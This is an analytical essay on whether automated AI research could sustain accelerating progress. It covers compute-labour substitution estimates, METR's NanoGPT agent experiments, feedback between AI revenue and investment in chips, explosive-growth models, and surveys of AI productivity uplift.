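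In the long run, r has to fall as software approaches its limits. Forethought concludes that AI research is more likely to sustain its own acceleration if full automation comes soon, because less of the possible progress will have been used up. By the same reasoning, an estimate based on data from 2012 to 2022 becomes a worse guide with each year before laboratories automate their research.

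## Would a fixed stock of chips stop the loop from sustaining itself?

Estimates of r come from years in which researchers kept getting more computing power, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration only AI labour grows. If past progress depended heavily on a growing supply of chips for testing ideas, those estimates overstate what a laboratory could achieve with the chips it already has. In practice, laboratories would keep buying chips for as long as they could finance them, but holding the stock fixed shows whether the loop could sustain itself without new ones.

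### When labour can replace experiments

The answer depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. Suppose a team wants to know which of 20 training settings works best. With plenty of chips, it can try all 20. With few chips, a researcher can study earlier results, rule out 18 settings and try the other two, so labour substitutes for compute. But if the team needs to know whether a new architecture works at the largest model size, it may have to train a model that large. Adding researchers won't make the result arrive sooner, so in this case labour and compute are complements.

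A standard formula covers both cases:

$$R = \left(aE^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

E is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), *a* is the weight of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The table holds compute fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and multiplies labour.

| Labour, relative to the start | Research input if σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
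|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the feedback loop once AI can do all research labour. If σ is above 1, efficiency growth can explode if r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it can explode only if r times labour's share of research input is above 1. If σ is below 1, research input hits a ceiling, and growth can explode only if beta is negative, so that discoveries get easier as efficiency rises. In that case a fixed human staff could cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

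A loop that meets these long-run conditions may still slow down at first. If σ is 2 and r is 1.2, progress accelerates only once labour supplies more than 83 per cent of research input. If labour starts by supplying half, AI labour must grow 25-fold to reach that share.

### What four laboratories bought

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one firm in one year. Their method assumes that a laboratory gets as much research as it can for its money, so that the last dollar achieves the same on staff as on chips. The formula then implies

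$$\ln\frac{E}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where H is the number of staff, w is their wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2.58, the laboratory buys six times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute triples relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and spending shifts towards staff.

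The estimate for raw compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run:

$$M = \frac{xE}{T}$$

T is the compute the firm uses to train its models. If experiments a thousandth the size of the latest model are informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which labour and experiments would be perfect complements.

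The versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so fast. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. Given the fall in its price, they would do this if compute could replace staff. But spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive, as experiments did, suggests that the laboratories couldn't do without it.

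Neither result is reliable. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to about 0. The near-frontier version rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) means little.

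Even the ratio for OpenAI in 2024 is in doubt, since another estimate is that about 90 per cent of its research and development compute went to experiments. A wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the ratio drifted over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Better software makes experiments cheaper

In the Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson reply that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If better algorithms made it possible to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level.

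Suppose doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so research input doubles regardless of σ. Compute is then no bottleneck, even if it is a perfect complement to labour, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is again that r is above 1.

The estimate for raw compute leaves out how much more each unit of compute achieves as algorithms improve. An informal re-estimate, which assumes that efficiency doubles every eight months, gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.89. With a standard error of 0.10, that is too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements.

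But experiments may not get cheaper as fast as efficiency rises. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes experiments only η per cent cheaper (η is the Greek letter eta), and labour can't replace them, research input eventually grows only η times as fast as efficiency. The condition becomes

$$r\,\eta > 1$$

The scale of the experiments matters because the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's team are 2.5-fold a year for leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If all experiments were small, η would be ln 1.5/ln 2.5, or about 0.44, and r would have to exceed 2.3, which is higher than most estimates for language models. Laboratories also run larger experiments, so η is probably higher than 0.44, but assuming it is 1 seems risky.

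The reply is even weaker for near-frontier experiments. If a laboratory uses better algorithms to train a better model on the same chips, an experiment that uses a thousandth of that model's training compute needs as much compute as before. The number of experiments is xE/T, which doesn't depend on efficiency. The laboratory could instead study models of a fixed quality, which need less compute as algorithms improve, but it would then learn less about its best models.

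It could also learn more from small experiments, which would raise x. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They expect abundant AI labour to help by finding bugs before a run starts, choosing more informative experiments and stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear. All of this seems plausible, but even a high x wouldn't keep the loop going unless it kept rising as the models improved.

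Research could also shift to work that needs few chips, such as writing better prompts or improving *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to tools and other models. No one knows whether such work could sustain fast progress for long.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Compute may also limit how much a better algorithm helps. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and the older LSTM networks at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a stricter standard, which takes more compute to reach. Most of the other innovations they tested gave about the same gain at every size.

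Their results, extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. That move and the better balance between model size and training data together make up 88 per cent of the gain in log units, and both changes bring larger gains at larger scale.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of *mixture-of-experts* transformers, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. As training runs get larger, their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Efficiency measured against an old method can thus keep rising for years without any new inventions, but this rise would stop if training runs stopped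 growing.

The evidence isn't conclusive, although Cunningham and colleagues call it that. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 depend on extending a trend far beyond that size. Epoch AI's 2024 study instead found a negligible effect when it allowed algorithms to change how steeply performance improved with scale. A version of its analysis with only this kind of progress predicted new models about as badly as versions with no progress. Epoch AI studied much larger models, but scale and date rose together in its data, which makes their effects hard to separate. Controlled experiments can separate them better, so at least the direction of the finding by Gundlach's team is probably right.

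In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. The usual model multiplies efficiency by training compute to get capability, C = AT. Their alternative is

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

Better algorithms then improve the model only while A is below T. The table compares the two when training compute stays at 100.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Capability if C = AT | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
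|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Once A passes 100, the elasticity of capability to efficiency falls from 1 to 0. Better algorithms no longer produce better AI researchers, so this feedback loop stops however high r is. The extra research is still useful if the laboratory later doubles its training compute. Capability then quadruples, because the laboratory already has algorithms that can use the new chips.

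Compute limits could prevent laboratories from finding such algorithms. A method that works well at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or do worse than the method it would replace. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may have to use a lot of compute before they can recognise a major advance.

### Would researchers look for different algorithms?

The best counter-argument is that researchers found algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have them. They would have had little reason to look for an architecture that needed a million times more compute than existed, and couldn't have tested it. If the number of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers would look for methods that make better use of a given amount of compute. Economists call this *directed technical change*. Cunningham and colleagues think this shift could still allow rapid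 self-improvement, and note that academic laboratories, which have few chips, already do some research of this kind.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what such research can achieve. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to METR (2026), contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes by April 2026. Many early improvements were known techniques from elsewhere. Since January 2025 most contributions have been original, and they have cut training time by 57 per cent, a 2.3-fold speedup, or nearly twofold a year.

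METR estimates that the whole contest took about 1,650 hours of human work, not counting the research that contributors borrowed. That is very little effort for so much progress at a fixed scale. At least one method that first appeared there, Muon, is now widely used to adjust models' parameters during training. But the contest rewards speed on a particular set of chips, and some of its tricks may be useless for a leading laboratory's models.

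### How much AI labour added on NanoGPT

METR then tested how far AI agents could continue this work on their own. It measured an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as humans would. Agents achieve more than humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To work out the cost of human labour, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who said that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and together saved an estimated 9.8 per cent of training time. Combining this with an AI model's estimates for the other contributions, METR estimated that each 1 per cent saving took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a beta of about 0 over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

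Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran the agents' solutions many times, because chance variation in training times can look like progress. In the reruns, the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

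Even these gains were only partly usable, because the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading training data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Cunningham and colleagues say the agents' performance roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars, whereas METR reports that the newer models kept improving with the logarithm of spending. These findings conflict less than they seem to. If an agent gains 0.2 per cent with each doubling of its budget, going from $1,000 to $2,000 brings as much as going from $5,000 to $10,000. The agent keeps improving, but that last $5,000 would have bought a 2 per cent gain if spent on human work.

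The *apple-picking model* of Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty offers an explanation for why running an agent twice would not double the improvement, even if the agent can improve a program for $1,000 when a human would need $2,500. In this model, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower apples. They find these quickly and cheaply, so a second run finds few that the first one missed. Humans are slower but can reach higher. The model predicts that agents do better than humans on small budgets and worse on large ones. It also predicts that agents find less where other agents have already worked, which may have lowered METR's results, since AI had produced some of the changes in the starting record.

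If this is right, the loop is weak when AI labour grows by adding copies of the same model. A more capable model could find improvements that the last one couldn't, so the loop would depend mainly on how much each generation widens the range of improvements it can find. The count of AI researchers in many models of an intelligence explosion would then overstate the growth in research labour.

The experiment provides less evidence about chips. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used their chips inefficiently, though it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised their maximum gain. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". On a problem this small, good judgement seems to replace many experiments, but it may not do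 so for a laboratory that has to test ideas on its largest models.

The dollar figures are also uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300 if a 1 per cent gain costs humans $2,500, but $120 if it costs $1,000 and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. A news report on the experiment, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, adds that the newest generation of models could change the results. If agents' returns stopped falling faster than humans' returns, the curves might never cross, which would leave the expenditure horizon undefined.

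### Training takes months

Even if a laboratory can run enough experiments, it still has to train each new generation of AI before that generation can do research. Pre-training a leading model can occupy large data centres for several months.

Eth and Davidson suggest that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have ten times as much effective compute. Long runs also make less sense when progress is fast, because the model might be obsolete by the time it is finished. Davidson and Houlden's simulation shortens runs in this way, and the delay from training barely changes its results. Laboratories could also improve existing models through shorter rounds of post-training.

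They argue that acceleration could continue as long as each run was somewhat shorter than the last, but that isn't quite enough. If runs take 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days, with each cut half the one before, they keep getting shorter but never take less than 30 days. For progress to accelerate without limit, the length of a run has to approach zero quickly.

Shorter runs also use less compute if the number of chips stays the same. In the ordinary model, cutting a run to a third of its length reduces capability by a factor of three, and better algorithms can make up the loss. In the extreme model of Cunningham and colleagues, once A exceeds T, the same cut reduces capability by a factor of nine, and better algorithms can't make up any of the loss. Training time is therefore a more serious obstacle if efficiency depends on scale.

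### A rough discount, and how to replace it with a measurement

Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2 on a fixed stock of chips, half their estimate for growing compute. They put r lower if progress requires large experiments and higher if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains. Another reason to expect a lower r is that growing compute kept opening up new scales, each with easy improvements that nobody had looked for. On a fixed stock, researchers would have to keep searching at scales where others had already found the easy improvements.

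The halving is a judgement, though it matches what the formula gives if σ is 1 and labour supplies half of research input. If σ is below 1 and experiments don't get cheaper, halving is too small a reduction, because labour's share keeps falling as AI labour becomes abundant. If experiments get cheaper as fast as efficiency rises, σ no longer matters and the fixed stock of chips gives little reason for a reduction. Acceleration could sustain itself in the upper part of the new range but not in the lower part, so the answer remains open.

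Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments on this question in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a direct test, in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compares their progress. Because this is expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

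The managers' answers might not settle much. The next table uses the same formula with equal weights and assumes progress is proportional to research input.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Progress with twice the labour | With ten times the labour | With a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

Few managers could say whether doubling their staff would raise progress by 33 or 46 per cent. A tenfold change would separate the two cases much better, and cutting a team's compute by nine tenths would free up chips instead of using more. The test would have to run long enough for the team to change its methods, because in the first few weeks it would mostly measure how badly people work when they can't run the experiments they planned.

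## Can revenue from AI keep the investment growing?

When a laboratory buys more chips with investors' money, its acceleration is input-driven. If its own AI earned the money, the purchase is also a result of progress in AI, which makes input-driven and returns-driven acceleration harder to tell apart. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop.

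Whether the loop from AI revenue to more chips counts as self-sustaining acceleration depends on what is held fixed. The definition given earlier fixes the stock of chips, which removes the loop, so it doesn't count. If only the number of people is fixed, chips bought with AI's earnings are part of the feedback. The practical question is whether chip purchases would continue if investors stopped adding money.

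### One company's revenue

Suppose a company spends all its revenue on chips that never wear out, and this year's revenue buys half as many chips as it already owns. Its compute therefore grows by 50 per cent this year. Its growth rate after that depends on how much additional revenue the new chips bring in.

| Extra revenue from 1% more compute | Revenue once compute has quadrupled | Yearly growth of compute at that point |
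|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 times | 25% |
| 1% | 4 times | 50% |
| 1.5% | 8 times | 100% |

The threshold is again an elasticity of 1, but the company also does research, and the two loops reinforce each other. In the notation used so far, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for both together is

$$r\psi+\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})+r\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(S_E+S_K)>1$$

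Y is revenue, T is training compute and D is data. $S_E$ and $S_K$ are the shares of research spending that go to experimental compute and to running AI researchers, respectively. The term rψ represents the research loop on a fixed stock of chips. The middle term covers revenue spent on training compute and data, which improve models directly, and the last term covers revenue spent on chips for research.

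Suppose r is 1, half of research spending goes on chips, data plays no role, and capability is proportional to effective compute. The condition simplifies to ψ + 1.5 $ε_{Y,C}$ > 1. If ψ is 0.5, the research loop alone would fade, but progress accelerates if a 1 per cent gain in capability raises revenue by more than 0.33 per cent. If ψ is 0, AI adds nothing to research, but progress still accelerates if the same gain raises revenue by more than 0.67 per cent. A company with a fixed staff could therefore accelerate its progress through sales alone.

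That conclusion holds only if the company keeps spending the same share of its revenue on chips and can keep buying them at the same price. A single company can roughly do this because its orders are a small part of the market. It can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. Neither is possible for the whole economy, where Y is GDP, so AI has to increase total output and the additional chips have to come from new factories. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop inside companies is already operating, but they expect larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

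### Technologies that help each other

Davidson and colleagues model this feedback across the whole economy in their working paper on explosive growth. In their model, several technologies improve at once, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software leads to better chip designs, and better chips can run more AI researchers who work on software. Higher economic output also funds more research on all of these technologies.

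With several technologies, a table of elasticities, the *feedback matrix*, replaces the single product rψ. Each entry gives the percentage by which one technology improves faster when the level of another is 1 per cent higher. Here is an invented example for two technologies:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.6% |
| Speed of chip improvement | +0.2% | +0.7% |

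Neither technology can sustain its own acceleration, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Suppose, however, that software gets 2 per cent better and chips get 1 per cent better. The speed of software improvement then rises by 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 per cent, and the speed of chip improvement rises by 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 per cent. In each case the percentage rise in speed is 1.1 times the percentage rise in the technology's level, so both growth rates have gone up.

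The factor 1.1 is the matrix's *dominant eigenvalue*, the largest number by which the matrix can multiply a combination of improvements without changing their proportions. Growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. When both technologies fall short on their own, growth still accelerates if the product of the two cross-links is larger than the product of the two shortfalls. In this example, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 is larger than 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If both cross-links were half as strong, their product would be 0.03, the eigenvalue would be 0.93, and progress would fade. Because the cross-links are multiplied, one weak link can prevent acceleration even if the other is strong. If chips did nothing for software research, the product would be zero however much software did for chips.

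### Why 13 per cent could be enough

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that growth would become explosive if AI did 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, including research. That share is surprisingly low, but a simplified model of such an economy gives the same number.

Let N be the amount of AI labour. It grows with the money spent on chips, with the computing power each dollar buys (H), and with algorithmic efficiency (A). If spending on chips is a constant share of output, then

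$$g_N = g_Y + g_H + g_A$$

The number of people is constant. AI does a share *f* of the tasks in each kind of work, and 1 per cent more AI labour raises the total labour input there by *f* per cent. Chip technology therefore grows at $r_H f_H g_N$ and software at $r_A f_A g_N$. General productivity, which depends on all other research, grows at $r_X f_X g_N$. In the production of goods and services, labour's share of income is $s_L$ and capital grows as fast as output, so

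$$g_Y = (1-s_L)\,g_Y + s_L f_Y\,g_N + r_X f_X\,g_N$$

Combining these equations gives the condition for explosive growth:

$$f_Y + r_A f_A + r_H f_H + \frac{r_X}{s_L}f_X > 1$$

If AI works only on software, this reduces to the software-only condition. A broader example uses Bloom and colleagues' returns of 5 for chips and 0.4 for the American economy, a return of 1 for AI software, and a labour share of 0.6. The weights on the four shares are then 1, 1, 5 and 0.67, which add up to 7.67. If *f* is the same everywhere, it has to exceed 1/7.67, or 13 per cent.

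That threshold is low mainly because of chips. Automating a task in chip research counts five times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because the returns to chip research have been so high in the past. If the return for chips were 2 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 21 per cent.

Growth would also rise well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. An economy could therefore have automated more than half the tasks needed for explosive growth while its growth was strong but not yet explosive.

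### A singularity within six years

In the paper's simple simulation, which is calibrated to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Economists call this a singularity.

The stripped-down condition can't reproduce the date, but it gives an idea of which assumptions matter for whether growth explodes at all.

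| Assumption | Left-hand side of the condition |
|---|---|
| All software research automated, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 |
| The same, but returns of 2 for chips instead of 5 | 1.18 |
| The same, but people keep a fifth of software research | 1.13 |
| All software research automated, nothing elsewhere | 1.00 |
| 5% elsewhere, but returns of 0.6 for software instead of 1 | 0.93 |

With a return (r) of exactly 1, automating software research alone brings the economy to the threshold, and the modest automation elsewhere pushes it over. Estimates of r for language models range from about 0.4 to 2.7, so we can't tell from them which side of the threshold the economy would be on. Davidson and colleagues note that an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause one.

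The simulation also assumes that AI's share of the work stays constant as AI labour becomes abundant, which excludes bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. If tasks are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI labour reduces its share in the other sectors from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, which lowers those sectors' contribution to the sum from 0.33 to 0.03. Davidson and colleagues call this effect *endogenous dampening* and consider such bottlenecks important.

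This kind of dampening doesn't occur in software research, because no human tasks remain there. As the other sectors contribute less, the condition again becomes whether r for software is above 1. Bottlenecks therefore remove most of what the economic loop added, unless AI takes over new tasks in the other sectors fast enough to offset the dampening.

The economic loop does help with one bottleneck, the shortage of chips for experiments. A laboratory that can buy more chips doesn't have to rely on research advancing without them.

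### What fast expansion costs

The price of chips isn't constant. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, models how AI automation would affect the world economy and includes the cost of expanding quickly. As in Davidson and colleagues' model, output funds AI investment, which in turn raises output, and both chips and software improve through research.

In GATE, the price of computing power rises with the speed of expansion. If new chips each year amount to a fraction *u* of the existing stock, their average cost, relative to a very slow expansion, is

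$$\frac{(1+a u)^{\chi}-1}{\chi\,a u}$$

where *a* and χ (chi) set the strength of the effect. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes about two years from the start of construction to production. It also assumes that the stock of compute loses about 30 per cent a year to wear and obsolescence. The next table uses an *a* of 1 and a χ of 3, chosen for illustration.

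| Yearly growth of the stock | New chips per year, relative to the stock | Average cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 3.3-fold | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 15-fold | 3.0 | 7.0 |

Going from 3.3-fold to 15-fold growth requires twice as many chips relative to the stock but more than four times as much money. Once expansion is very fast, doubling the money available for each existing chip raises the rate of purchases by only about a quarter. An economic loop could still accelerate under these costs, but much less sharply than if chip prices stayed the same.

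In GATE, an imaginary planner also chooses how much to invest so as to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption, rather than investing a fixed share of output. The planner looks ahead, so it can spend heavily on chips before AI has produced much, as real investors have done. But it counts benefits that no company could charge for, so it probably invests more in research than companies would. An optional setting corrects for this by making research look less productive to the planner than it is. Another makes the planner unsure whether full automation is possible, which tends to delay investment.

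GATE instead understates general productivity, because it ignores any contribution of AI to research outside AI. It also has no prices, interest rates or competing companies. It can show how much investment in AI might be worthwhile for an economy, but not whether lenders would finance it.

### Revenue so far

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though Anthropic is an outlier. American spending on AI compute has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If both rates continue, revenue will eventually catch up with spending, but the gap in dollars will get much larger first.

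Take a laboratory that spends $30 billion a year and earns $10 billion.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Needed from investors ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 72 | 30 | 42 |
| 2 | 173 | 90 | 83 |
| 3 | 415 | 270 | 145 |
| 4 | 995 | 810 | 185 |
| 5 | 2,389 | 2,430 | 0 |

Investors have to provide $475 billion before the laboratory's revenue covers its costs, even though revenue grows faster than costs throughout. If revenue grew only 2.4-fold a year, it would never cover them. The figures for years 4 and 5 are implausibly large for one laboratory, so in practice spending would have to slow down before revenue covered it.

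Laboratories are roughly where this example is in its early years. Cunningham and colleagues report that external investment, not revenue, finances most of their spending, though they don't give a percentage. For now, then, the loop depends largely on investors' expectations. When a model improves, investors expect later models to earn more, and they pay for chips in advance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how much additional budget a gain in capability brings in through revenue or investment, and would like to know how better models affect laboratories' financing costs. Nobody has published good estimates.

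There is much less evidence of the loop through the whole economy. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham's team cites, about nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI hadn't affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. A 0.8 per cent rise in world output would be worth about $1 trillion a year. That is not much more than the $730 billion that four companies plan to invest in 2026 alone, and AI companies could collect only part of the gain.

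Executives may not notice gains that are spread over many small tasks, and they may expect too little from future models. The survey also leaves out what AI is worth to people at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots, and concluded that the benefit to users is substantially larger than companies' revenue. That leaves some room for higher prices, though competition limits how much of the benefit each laboratory can charge for.

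AI revenue can grow fast while AI has little effect on productivity, as long as that revenue is a small part of the economy. Companies can pay for AI out of their existing software budgets, or try it before they know whether it helps. But revenue can't keep tripling for long that way. The loop inside AI companies seems strong now, but it will eventually depend on the loop through GDP, which still seems weak.

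### If progress slows while the debts remain

A loop that depends on investors' expectations can also work in reverse. Suppose new models stop improving as fast as investors hoped, and the laboratory in the example can't raise the $20 billion it needs in year 0. Its models are as good as before and its customers still pay $10 billion, but it has to cut spending by two thirds. A slowdown in capability growth is therefore enough to make investment fall. Lower investment then slows capability growth further, which confirms the investors' doubts.

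Debt makes the cut in investment deeper. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 billion at 8 per cent interest to buy chips, and the chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year. It needs $8 billion for interest and $30 billion for replacements to keep its computing power constant. If it earns $60 billion after running costs, it has $22 billion left for expansion. If it earns only $25 billion, it can replace only a little over half of the lost value, and its computing power shrinks by 13 per cent a year. Without the debt, it would shrink by 5 per cent. If lenders also wanted a fifth of the loan back each year, the company couldn't pay them even if it bought no chips.

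The chips would survive a bankruptcy. A new owner who bought them at a third of their original price could make money at rental prices that had bankrupted the old one, and cheap computing power would help the remaining laboratories and their customers. The 30 per cent annual loss might also shrink in a slump, since chips become obsolete more slowly when fewer new ones arrive. The lasting damage would be to new orders. If nobody bought new chips and the annual loss stayed at 30 per cent, the stock would halve in about two years.

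Investment is unlikely to stop completely, because the largest buyers are established companies with income from other businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together generated about as much cash from their operations as they invested. They could keep investing at that level without new loans, as long as their other businesses held up and their shareholders agreed. If easy credit ended, their spending would stop growing, and laboratories that depend on outside money could end up being sold to one of the larger companies.

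If spending stayed level, the growth in research input that has driven progress would still end, except for what falling chip prices add. Efficiency would keep improving for some years, as it does after any surge. That improvement would speed up only if the research loop could sustain itself with little new money.

Slower sales could start the same sequence even if the models kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues warn that minor obstacles to releasing models, including political ones, would slow revenue growth and with it chip purchases.

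How long a slump lasted would depend on whether customers kept finding new uses for models that had nearly stopped improving. If the laboratory in the example held its spending at $30 billion and its revenue grew by 50 per cent a year, revenue would cover spending in less than three years. Its survival until then would depend largely on when its loans fell due.

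## How much does AI speed up AI research now?

METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic's employees estimated their own gain from AI at about twelvefold, while technical workers whom METR surveyed in the spring estimated theirs at 1.4- to 2-fold. These figures come from different people and models, but they differ mostly because they measure different things. None of them directly measures how much AI adds to research input, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on that.

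### Why tenfold faster coding isn't tenfold faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, a project that took 40 hours takes 22, so the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. Computer scientists call this kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law.

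Research also needs chips. If labour counts for a third of research input, multiplying labour by 1.8 multiplies research input by only 1.2. With lambda at 0.5, efficiency at first grows 1.1 times as fast as before.

| What an observer measures | Increase |
|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 10 times |
| Projects finished per researcher | 1.8 times |
| Research input | 1.2 times |
| Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, at first | 1.1 times |

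The volume of code is an even worse measure of research speed. If the researcher still spends 20 hours a week coding, they produce ten times as much code but may not finish any more projects, because each project still needs 20 hours of thought.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Claude, the company's AI model, now writes most of that code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint.

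### What people say about their own productivity

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and tried to separate AI's effect on their speed from its effect on the value of their work. The two can differ because a researcher may use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken far longer but hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR measured value with three questions, including how many copies of the respondent without AI a team would need as a replacement. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

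On one of these questions, respondents in retrospect put their uplift at 1.3-fold for March 2025. They estimated twofold for March 2026 and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

There are good reasons to suspect that the true gains are smaller. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value.

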